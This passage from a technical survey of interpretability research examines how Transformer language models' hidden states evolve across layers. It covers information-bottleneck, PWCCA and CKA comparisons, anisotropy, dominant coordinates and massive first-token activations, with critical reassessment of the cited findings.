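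The three models still differ in more than what they predict. The next-word model can attend only to earlier tokens. The masked model trains on damaged text, and it trained for a million steps, while the other two trained until they stopped improving. The translation encoder also learns from the German side of the data. Any of these factors, rather than the prediction task, could explain a difference between the models, and Voita and colleagues tested only the effect of damaged text separately (discussed below).

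### How much a state reveals about its word

Voita and colleagues start from the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good representation $\tilde{X}$ of an input $X$ should keep. It should contain as much information as possible about the output $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the input, so training should increase

$$I(\tilde{X};Y) - \beta\, I(\tilde{X};X)$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost of keeping information. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A single token's state also has a second job, because other tokens draw on it through attention. It may therefore have to keep information that its own prediction doesn't need.

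Calculating mutual information requires counting how often each state occurs with each word, and vectors of 512 numbers practically never repeat. Earlier work on this theory had divided each coordinate into bins, which is feasible for the 12 neurons per layer it dealt with but not for 512. Voita and colleagues clustered the vectors instead. At each layer they collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters with a variant of k-means, and replaced each vector with the number of its cluster. Then

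$$I(C;T) = \sum_{c,t} p(c,t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}$$

where $p(c,t)$ is the share of occurrences that belong to word $t$ and fall into cluster $c$. Take two equally common words. If every cluster contains only one of them, the cluster number gives the word away and the information is 1 bit. If each cluster is 90% one word and 10% the other, it is 0.53 bits, and if all clusters are evenly mixed, it is 0.

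Information about the current word fell from layer to layer in the next-word model, and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell and then recovered over the top two layers. Voita and colleagues gave the masked model intact text for this measurement, so it had to produce the same word it had received.

They also measured information about the output word. For the masked model, they used only the tokens that the program had replaced with a random word, because the input and output words differ for those tokens. In both models, information about the input word fell while information about the output word rose. They call the masked model's two stages context encoding and token reconstruction.

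The input is rarely lost in the strict sense. Two different words almost never produce exactly the same vector, so the full vector nearly always identifies its word. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) makes the related point that if every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. A falling curve in Voita and colleagues' plot therefore means that states of different words have moved close enough together to share clusters.

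This weakens one of their inferences. They argue that the masked model must recover the word's identity from other tokens, since processing a state can't add information about its input. That holds for exact mutual information, but an estimate based on clusters can rise because a layer enlarges a small difference already in the state. The argument is reliable only for the randomly replaced tokens, whose vectors initially contain no information about the correct word.

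### Comparing whole layers

Voita and colleagues consider mutual information hard to estimate from a finite sample, so they checked their account with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA compares two tables of states for the same tokens, such as those from layers 3 and 4 of one model or from layer 3 of two models. The coordinates of the two tables needn't correspond, so the method looks for weighted sums of each table's coordinates that correlate with each other.

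1. Subtract the mean from every coordinate in both tables.
2. Rotate and rescale each cloud of points so that it has the same variance in every direction.
3. Find the weighted sum of coordinates in the first table and the one in the second that correlate most strongly across the tokens. Their correlation is $\rho_1$.
4. Find the next best pair among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair. Its correlation is $\rho_2$. Continue until no directions are left. (A singular value decomposition of the covariance between the two rescaled tables gives all pairs at once.)

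Two layers of 512 coordinates yield 512 correlations between 0 and 1. An older method, SVCCA, drops the directions with little variance and takes the plain mean of the correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, concluded that a plain mean underestimates similarity. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many of the correlations kept changing long after the network had stopped getting better at its task. These directions are probably noise. Morcos and colleagues therefore use a weighted mean:

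$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |h_i \cdot z_j|$$

Here $h_i$ lists the values of the $i$-th weighted sum for all tokens, $z_j$ lists the values of the first table's $j$-th coordinate, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Directions that account for more of the first layer's activity get larger weights. In tests on artificial data with a known shared signal, adding noise directions lowered the plain mean but left the weighted mean largely stable. Because the weights come from the first table only, swapping the tables changes the result.

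Step 2 discards how far each cloud extends in each direction. Suppose a layer takes two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and multiplies one by 100. Angles and nearest neighbours change drastically, but both correlations are 1 and the PWCCA distance is 0. Morcos and colleagues want this because the next layer usually begins with a linear transformation anyway. Two networks can also learn solutions that differ only by a linear transformation, and cosine and Euclidean distance don't show that these are equivalent. A PWCCA distance and an angular distance between the same two layers therefore measure different properties.

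Methods of this kind need many more tokens than coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same value for all layers with at least as many independent directions as data points. Voita and colleagues used over 100,000 tokens for 512 coordinates when they compared whole layers, so this problem doesn't affect that comparison.

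### What the nearest neighbours have in common

PWCCA measures how much a layer changes but not what it changes. To find out what changes, Voita and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour test described earlier to 100 random words from the 5,000 most common, with 1,000 occurrences of each, and examined four properties.

For word identity, they made the test harder by adding 9,000 occurrences of the ten words closest to the tested word in the model's input embeddings, so a random neighbour would be the same word about 10% of the time. For position, they averaged the difference in sentence position between an occurrence and its five nearest neighbours. For adjacent words, they checked whether neighbours had the same word on their left or right.

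The fourth property is the CCG supertag (from combinatory categorial grammar), a label for a word's syntactic category that also encodes what the word combines with. The tag of "likes" in "Mary likes cats" specifies a noun phrase on the left and another on the right, so the two sides of a tag can be tested separately. A tagging program produced the tags, so they contain some errors.

The translation encoder changed its states less at each higher layer, as measured by PWCCA. It kept most of the information about word identity, and it kept information about position better than the other two models did. The top layer still contained a word's approximate position in the sentence. This fits the encoder's role, because the decoder needs information from the top layer about which words the sentence contains and in what order. The encoder predicts nothing itself, so it doesn't need to reorganise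 its states at the end.

In the next-word model, the amount of change did not shrink steadily from layer to layer. Information about the token's identity and position faded. The previous word came to have less influence on a state's neighbours, and the following word came to have more. The model can't attend to the following word, so that word's growing influence must reflect the model's prediction. Supertags showed a similar shift. Information about the left side of the tag first built up and then declined, while information about the right side grew. The model seems to work out the syntax of the text so far and then drop part of it in favour of what comes next.

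In the masked model, adjacent words gained importance up to the second layer and lost it afterwards. The supertag also mattered less in the higher layers. Voita and colleagues relate this to Tenney and colleagues' finding that BERT's top layers contribute less to grammatical tasks than the layers below them. Word identity mattered less and then more again, as it had with the clusters. This is useful confirmation because the neighbour test uses a different sample and doesn't depend on how k-means divides the space. But the test depends on distances, so it can't show whether the identity was ever absent from the vector.

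Measured by PWCCA, the translation and masked models were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because both models can attend to the whole sentence and both have to deal with the current word rather than the next one. Their design doesn't separate these two reasons, because a next-word model's training task goes together with its one-way attention. Separating them would require, for example, a translation encoder restricted to earlier tokens.

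They also suggest why masked training had produced better starting points for other tasks than next-word training had. The top layer of a next-word model has lost information about the current word and the past, and it can only predict the future. This reasoning applies to the top layer, but the left side of the supertag was most prominent further down, so a task that needs the syntax of the preceding text could use a middle layer. The later success of GPT-type models at generating text is consistent with the explanation, because generating text requires only the next word.

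### Frequent words change, rare words influence

Voita and colleagues also asked which tokens change most and which most affect others. To measure change, they calculated the PWCCA distance between consecutive layers separately for each group of tokens. To measure influence, they processed each sentence twice, the second time preventing the other tokens from attending to a chosen token at one layer, and measured how much the other tokens' states differed between the two runs. The influence test intervenes on the model, so it shows cause and effect, which the distance between layers doesn't.

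Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer of the translation and next-word models. In the next-word model, the gap narrowed in the upper layers, perhaps because these layers mainly predict the next word and the frequency of the current one matters less. The masked model behaved differently in its two stages, and rare words changed more in the final stage, when the model rebuilds each word's identity. Parts of speech followed the same pattern as frequency, with prepositions and conjunctions changing more than other words and influencing them less.

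The feed-forward network changes token states without adding new context, so Voita and colleagues go a little too far when they read the amount of change as the amount of information a token receives from its context. The effect of frequency may also have a simpler explanation. A group of very frequent tokens contains only a few distinct words, so word identity accounts for less of the variation within the group and context for more. Adding context would then change the group's PWCCA more even if every token received the same update.

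Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, and the effect was extreme at the first layer of the translation encoder and at all layers of the next-word model. In the lower layers of the masked model, however, rare tokens were not the most influential. Voita and colleagues suspected that masked training teaches a model not to rely heavily on any one word before it has processed the context, because the word may be wrong. To test this, they retrained the translation and next-word models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. This difference between the models therefore comes from the corrupted training input, not from what they predict. The same group had earlier found an attention head in the first layer of translation encoders that mostly attends to the rarest word in the sentence. Given the retraining results,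 they think this head is likely a product of overfitting.

### The t-SNE plots beside the percentages

The first t-SNE plot shows many occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" at each layer. The four words mix together in the translation and next-word models but separate in the masked model. Measured by neighbour percentages, the translation encoder keeps most of the information about word identity, although in this plot it appears to lose about as much as the next-word model does.

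The plot and the percentages can both be correct. The plot covers four forms of one verb that all three models already place close together in their input embeddings, and which the encoder may merge more than most words. The percentages are averages over 100 words, each tested against its ten closest competitors in the full space. The general claim rests on these percentages, and the plot is an example that is untypical of one of the three models.

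For the masked model's plot, Voita and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens, as in training. At the first layer, the masked occurrences form a cluster of their own, whichever verb form they replace. In higher layers, they separate by the word that was hidden. The plot directly shows the model reconstructing words from context, because the input vectors of masked tokens contain no information about the missing word. An average over all occurrences would hide this.

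A second plot shows occurrences of "it", coloured by position in the sentence. The colours are visibly in order even in the last layer of the translation encoder. The average distance in position had already shown that this layer preserves position, and the plot suggests that the states change gradually along the sentence instead of forming separate groups for early and late words. A third plot shows occurrences of "is" regrouping by supertag. Like other t-SNE plots, all three show which occurrences group together at one layer but not how far any of them has moved.

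### CKA, the later alternative to PWCCA

In the same year, Kornblith and colleagues criticised canonical correlation for ignoring how much a representation is stretched in each direction, and proposed a replacement called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar directions of large variance, so they argue that the variance in a direction is part of what a network has learned and that a similarity measure should take it into account.

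CKA compares relations between tokens instead of coordinates. For each layer, one subtracts the mean state and fills a table with the dot products between all pairs of tokens. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as two long vectors. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred states, with one row per token, this equals

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

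where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating a layer or multiplying all of its states by one number leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching one direction does not. In the example above, where a layer multiplies one of two coordinates by 100, linear CKA is 0.71, while PWCCA finds no difference. A variant uses an RBF kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance.

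To compare the methods, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different starting weights and checked how often each layer's most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. On small image networks, linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time and PWCCA 11.1%, about the same as guessing among nine layers. This result made CKA popular, but it doesn't carry over to Transformers. They repeated the test with English-to-German translation encoders much like the one Voita and colleagues studied, treating the attention and feed-forward parts as 12 separate sublayers. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time:

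| State taken after | PWCCA | Linear CKA | RBF CKA (width 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 88.5% | 78.6% | 92.3% |
| Rescaling of coordinates | 88.9% | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| Attention or feed-forward step | 96.1% | 86.0% | 89.1% |
| Addition to the residual stream | 87.0% | 73.6% | 98.1% |

PWCCA was better than linear CKA in three of the four places, including the residual stream. The failure on image networks is therefore no reason to distrust Voita and colleagues' PWCCA results. But CKA showed that after the rescaling step, attention sublayers resembled each other more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers. Canonical correlation missed this because it ignores rescaling by design, so its values before and after the step were identical.

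Outliers can distort CKA. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that linear CKA between a set of states and a copy of it drops to nearly zero if a single point in the copy moves far enough away. For $n$ points that vary along $D$ effective directions, the limit is about $\sqrt{D}/n$ when the moved point started at a typical distance from the mean. With 10,000 points and 100 directions, that is 0.001, although 9,999 points haven't moved. The first token of a text in GPT-2 or LLaMA is such an outlier in the middle layers, where its vector is extremely long, so a CKA comparison that includes it may mostly reflect that one token. Outliers can also raise CKA. The paper cites an earlier finding that a few dominant examples caused the high CKA between late layers of large image networks. It also cites work in which deleting low-variance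 directions made probes much less accurate but hardly changed CKA. A word's identity could therefore fade into low-variance directions with little change in CKA.

Small samples are another problem because they inflate the score. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with $p$ coordinates and $n$ tokens, the usual formula gives roughly $p/(p+n)$ instead of 0. With 768 coordinates, that is 0.88 for 100 tokens and 0.07 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with corrections for this bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no correction can remove it entirely. Instead of the cosine, they study the distance between the two tables, which has an unbiased estimate, but they don't claim that the distance is the better measure in general.

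*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that CKA gives different values for the same data depending on the kernel, estimator and scoring method. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero, for example because one duplicates or rescales some of its features.

None of this has displaced CKA, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. *MIPIC* (2026), a method for training text embeddings that remain useful when shortened, mentions canonical correlation only to explain that CKA is preferable because canonical correlation is fragile and slow for large vectors. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting during fine-tuning, defines CKA together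 with a variant, CKNNA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) finds that one extreme point can bring CKNNA close to zero. This happens because standard software uses the dot product to decide which points are near, and a very long vector has a large dot product with many others.

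When comparing the layers of one model, the choice between PWCCA and CKA depends on whether stretching a direction should count as change. PWCCA is better for studying what a later layer could still recover, while CKA is better for studying whether a layer has rearranged the tokens relative to each other. CKA is suitable for this only if outliers are removed and the sample is large.

### Next-word models at larger scale

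Six layers is very few by current standards. Large language models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA are next-word models. According to Voita and colleagues, the states in next-word models gradually take on information about the next word and give up information about the current one.

Three studies of larger models (Variengien and Winsor; Rana; Doimo and colleagues) support the first part, since in all of them the answer emerged around or after the middle of the network.

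Those studies provide little evidence on the second part, because they follow the last token of a prompt towards its answer and don't track what happens to that token's own identity. Gradual dilution is more likely than true loss, because the input vector normally stays in the residual stream's sum but makes up a shrinking share of it as the sum grows. Occurrences of the same word could stop being nearest neighbours without any layer removing the word. Voita and colleagues' neighbour test would detect either process in a large model, and a probe for the current word at the same layers could distinguish them.

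## Why unrelated tokens can look alike: cosine similarity and a few dominant coordinates

A cosine similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of "dog" means little if "dog" and "Tuesday" reach 0.99. Ethayarajh (2019) therefore measured the average cosine similarity between random words at each layer before asking how much context changes a word's representation. This average would be 0 if hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, but it was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this tendency to point in similar directions anisotropy.

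### Three measures and a baseline

Ethayarajh compared 12-layer BERT, 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, an older two-layer model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. The input was a collection of sentences in which the same words recur in different contexts. The study used three measures, each calculated separately for every layer:

- Self-similarity is the average cosine between all pairs of a word's occurrences. It is 1 if context has no effect.
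- Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each token of a sentence and the mean of that sentence's tokens.
- Maximum explainable variance is the share of the variation among a word's occurrences that their first principal component accounts for. Ethayarajh uses it as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them all.

To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh estimated the average cosine $b_\ell$ of random words at each layer and subtracted it from the first two measures, so that

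$$\text{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - b_\ell$$

The third measure has its own baseline, the variance that the first component explains among random words.

| | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random words | Near 0 at the input, higher above | Mostly rises, but is higher at layer 11 than at layer 12 | About 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbs to almost 1 |
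| Self-similarity, adjusted | Falls with depth | Falls with depth | Falls to almost 0 |
| Intra-sentence similarity, adjusted | Rises with depth | Mostly falls with depth | Close to 0 in most layers |
| Explainable variance, adjusted | Below 5% | Below 5% | Below 5% |

Ethayarajh concluded that higher layers make word representations more specific to their context, most of all in GPT-2. The representations of words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, although these words have few meanings, so the variation seems to depend on how many different contexts a word appears in rather than how many meanings it has.

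The baseline correction itself produces part of the fall in self-similarity. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the adjusted value can't exceed $1 - b_\ell$. In GPT-2's last layer, where $b_\ell$ is almost 1, the adjusted self-similarity has to be almost 0 whatever the model does with context. Suppose that every state is the sum of a vector common to all tokens and a part of its own at right angles to it, and that all states have equal length. If the parts belonging to one word have an average cosine of $s$, then

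$$\text{SelfSim} = b + (1-b)\,s$$

and the adjusted value is $(1-b)s$. It falls as $b$ rises even if $s$ stays the same. Dividing the adjusted value by $1-b$ recovers $s$.

The baseline for sentences doesn't match its measure either. Ethayarajh compares each token with the mean of its sentence, which includes that token, while the baseline compares separate tokens. For $n$ token vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of $b$, the average cosine with their mean is $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)b)/n}$. Ten token vectors at right angles to each other therefore score 0.32 against a baseline of 0. ELMo and BERT stayed above 0.20 in all but one layer. Ethayarajh took this to mean that the words of a sentence resemble each other more than random words do, but unrelated words could produce the same result.

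The 5% figure for explainable variance is also doubtful. The paper's formula is $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of vectors for a word's occurrences. For vectors of similar length, this ratio can't be much lower than their average cosine. That average is above 0.6 in GPT-2, yet Ethayarajh reports an unadjusted ratio of around 30%. The software presumably subtracted a mean vector. If so, the figure measures how a word's occurrences scatter around their mean, not how well the mean could replace them. Fixed vectors can be quite good substitutes. Those that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer did better than GloVe, a standard set of fixed word vectors, on most word-similarity and analogy tests.

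### One term per coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates the high cosines come from. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

One large coordinate that all tokens share can supply nearly the whole sum. Take two made-up tokens:

| | Coordinate 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
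| Token A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 12 | |
| Token B | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 12 | |
| Contribution to the cosine | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

A and B have a cosine of 0.07 on the first four coordinates and 0.92 on all five. A third token C, with coordinates (1, 2, −2, 2, 12), does resemble A, with a cosine of 0.93 on the first four coordinates and 0.99 on all five. Including the large fifth coordinate therefore reduces the difference in cosine between the related pair (A and C) and the unrelated pair (A and B) from 0.86 to 0.07.

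Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The models were BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a next-word model with a modified training task), each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 0.48 | 5% | 16% |
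| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, input | 0.07 | 16% | 27% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 70% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy comes from a few "rogue" coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. This fits the upper layers well, but not the input layer of GPT-2, where the average cosine is 0.48 and no coordinate stands out. They also report that removing five coordinates brings the average below 0.25 in every layer. That can't be true of GPT-2's input layer, because the five largest coordinates there account for at most 26% of the average, and removing them would leave it above 0.35.

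A shared coordinate that never changes would do limited harm. It would raise all cosines but mostly keep their order, as with A, B and C. A coordinate that varies a lot does more damage, because the cosine then mainly reflects that coordinate. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributor and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones could explain. At the input of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet it was over 99%. It was 82% in GPT-2's last layer, 21% in BERT's, 5% in BERT's layer 11 and 3% in XLNet's last layer. In these last cases, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. (They also give results for removing three and five coordinates, but the two columns are identical for every Transformer and layer, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

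A coordinate that has the same value for every token doesn't affect Euclidean distance. In BERT's last layer, distances computed without the most variable coordinate still explained 99% of the variation in the full distances. But in GPT-2's middle layers, distances computed without a few coordinates explained almost none of it, so Euclidean distance can also be dominated by a few coordinates. The Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures and are best ignored.

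The dominant coordinates encode fairly trivial information. Their values depend strongly on whether the token is a full stop or the first token of the text. They also affect the output less than their size suggests. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate in the last four layers to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. In BERT's final layer, the mismatch between the coordinates' influence on the cosine and their effect on the predictions was smaller.

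### What standardising does to the layer curves

The simplest remedy is to standardise: subtract each coordinate's mean over a large sample and divide by its standard deviation.

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Each coordinate then has the same spread, so none can dominate merely because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's states over 200 to 500 sentences, calculated the cosine between the words in each pair at every layer, and correlated these cosines with the ratings.

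Without a correction, agreement with the human ratings dropped in the last layers, which had led others to conclude that these layers lose general word meaning and specialise in the training task. After standardisation, the late layers matched the human ratings as well as the middle layers did, or better. The late layers still held the information, but the uncorrected cosine didn't reflect it. Removing five coordinates also kept self-similarity high at every layer of every model. Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer is almost entirely context-specific therefore depends heavily on a few coordinates. Voita and colleagues' neighbour test could have the same weakness, so anyone who applies it to a larger model should run it on standardised states too.

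Other corrections worked less consistently. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also vary a lot. A method called all-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and then removes the leading principal components (here seven), left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa in poor agreement with human judgements. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector improved every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

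Standardising has two drawbacks. It gives a coordinate that contains only noise the same weight as an informative one, and its result depends on the choice of axes, unlike an ordinary cosine. In real models, unlike the simplified ones of Elhage and colleagues, the axes have some meaning, because normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Timkey and van Schijndel cite work that attributes much of the problem to these factors.

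### The first token

A second kind of large value affects very few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for single numbers in the hidden states that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the 40,000 numbers of a short text. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. These values always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, while some other models also have them at commas or words such as "and" and "of".

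They appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Ning and colleagues found that the long first-token vectors of GPT-2 and LLaMA follow the same pattern. They also gave each model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, as the only input. In LLaMA, the great majority of these tokens got a very long vector, so the effect comes from being first in the text, not from the special start symbol. LLaMA's input has no position vector, so the model must detect the first position in some other way, perhaps because the first token can attend only to itself.

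Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the jump to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward network. The position of this coordinate is fixed for each model. When its value is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the network's output becomes a mixture of a few columns of its second matrix. Those columns already have extreme values in the coordinates where the jump occurs.

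Sun and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity, but setting them to their average over other texts left it at 5.47. The model therefore needs these values, even though they contain almost no information about the text. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens with massive activations and receive nearly the same value vector from them every time, which amounts to adding a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit learned constant in each attention head, the massive activations never developed and performance was the same. They didn't test this in larger models.

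Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2 can do without its dominant coordinates, but they removed coordinates near the end of the network, after most of the attention steps that could use the massive values. Sun and colleagues intervened near the beginning, in different models, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

The first token isn't the reason that random tokens look alike. In texts of 128 tokens, like those in Timkey and van Schijndel's sample, fewer than 2% of random pairs include a first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, but pairs of other tokens still averaged 0.62. Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish massive activations from "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

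### How one vector takes over an average or a PCA

The two largest activations in Sun and colleagues' example from LLaMA2-7B are 2,622 and 1,547. A token vector containing both has a length of about 3,040. An ordinary token's vector in the same layer has 4,096 coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.2, so its length is about 19 if the coordinates are roughly normally distributed.

If we average the token vectors of a 20-token sentence, the first token's long vector contributes 3,040 / 20 = 152 to the mean, and the other 19 together contribute at most 18. The mean therefore points within 7 degrees of the first token's vector. Because the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, the averages of two unrelated sentences would have a cosine similarity above 0.97.

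This may also explain Ethayarajh's result for sentences in GPT-2. Ten token vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of 0.6 should score about 0.2 after the adjustment, but GPT-2's sentences scored close to 0. If the first token dominated the sentence mean, the other tokens would have had a low cosine with that mean even if they were similar to each other.

PCA works with squared lengths, so the effect is stronger. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, this one vector would account for about 93% of the sum of all squared lengths, and the first axis would point almost exactly along it. The plot would show one isolated point and a clump, as van Aken and colleagues saw with GPT-2. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that when the first token's vector is much longer than the rest, the table of states has one dominant direction. Across six models,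 as the first token's vector grew longer, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions (r = −0.9 on average).

Massive activations can also corrupt the recorded values. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), those in Google's Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold. The software then records them as infinity, which makes any mean or distance that includes an affected token useless.

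### Why states share a direction

Researchers disagree about the cause of anisotropy. An older explanation attributes it to the training task and the many rare words in any text. At almost every training step, a given rare token is a wrong answer, so training pushes its output vector away from the current hidden state. Rare tokens are all pushed in much the same direction, so their vectors end up similar. This could help explain the average of 0.48 at GPT-2's input, since GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output.

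*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) argues that rare words don't fully explain anisotropy. It found anisotropy in language models that build words from characters, and in image and audio models, which have no rare words. Untrained Transformer layers also showed signs of it. The paper acknowledges that its results on untrained layers don't account for the effects of training, and that its correlation test was unreliable for GPT-2. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) adds that queries and keys become anisotropic during training, as the model learns to concentrate its attention on a few tokens.

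There is also a mathematical argument that attention pulls tokens together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat depth as time and tokens as moving particles:

$$\dot{x}_i(t) = \sum_j P_{ij}(t)\, V x_j(t)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $V$ is the value matrix. The model has one attention head, the same weights at every layer and unlimited depth, with no feed-forward network or normalisation. Without normalisation the tokens usually grow exponentially, so the results concern the rescaled tokens $z_i = e^{-tV}x_i$.

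If $V$ is the identity matrix, one step of the layer-by-layer version with step size 1 is

$$z_i^{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} z_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j P_{ij} z_j$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each token moves to a point within the region that the tokens already span, and this region can only shrink. Meanwhile the unscaled tokens get longer, which enlarges the differences between attention scores until each token attends to only a few "leaders". Under a condition on the query and key matrices, Geshkovski and colleagues prove that every token ends up at zero or on the boundary of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. In simulations, nearly all tokens went to the polytope's corners, and there were far fewer corners than tokens. For a more realistic $V$, whose largest eigenvalue is positive and belongs to a single direction, the tokens approach at most three parallel planes.

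Tokens can cluster without being anisotropic. The corners of the polytope can lie in opposite directions, so that tokens form tight groups while their average cosine stays near 0. The result with the planes is closer to anisotropy. If $V$ is also symmetric, undoing the rescaling implies that the component along the leading direction outgrows all others, so nearly all tokens end up pointing along that direction or exactly opposite to it. This resembles the dominance of one coordinate, but the average cosine is high only if most tokens point the same way.

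The theorems don't give the speed of clustering, but Geshkovski and colleagues saw most tokens cluster after a few layers in simulations. In a minimal model with normalisation, *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that diffuse attention averages all tokens into one direction, while sharper attention produces many small clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that sharp attention causes anisotropy. Neither theory includes a feed-forward network, where Mao and colleagues located the cause of the massive activations.

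### Between prompts and within one prompt

Attention mixes tokens only within a prompt. If this mixing is why states become similar, cosine similarity should rise between tokens of the same prompt but not necessarily between tokens of different prompts.

The available measurements fit this. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts at every layer except the last, which the final normalisation alters drastically. The average was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little with depth. They contrast this with *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that the cosines between tokens of one prompt rise through the layers of LLaMA.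 They consider such a rise natural, since the tokens of a prompt influence one another and share a context.

The flat curves also qualify Ethayarajh's finding that anisotropy generally grows with depth. Ethayarajh measured all words, while Schulte and Rügamer measured only the last tokens of prompts, but unrelated texts evidently don't have to be highly similar in a modern model. Pythia's value of 0.8 doesn't show that it distinguishes prompts less well than Llama does. One large shared coordinate could account for the difference, and Schulte and Rügamer didn't split the cosine by coordinate.

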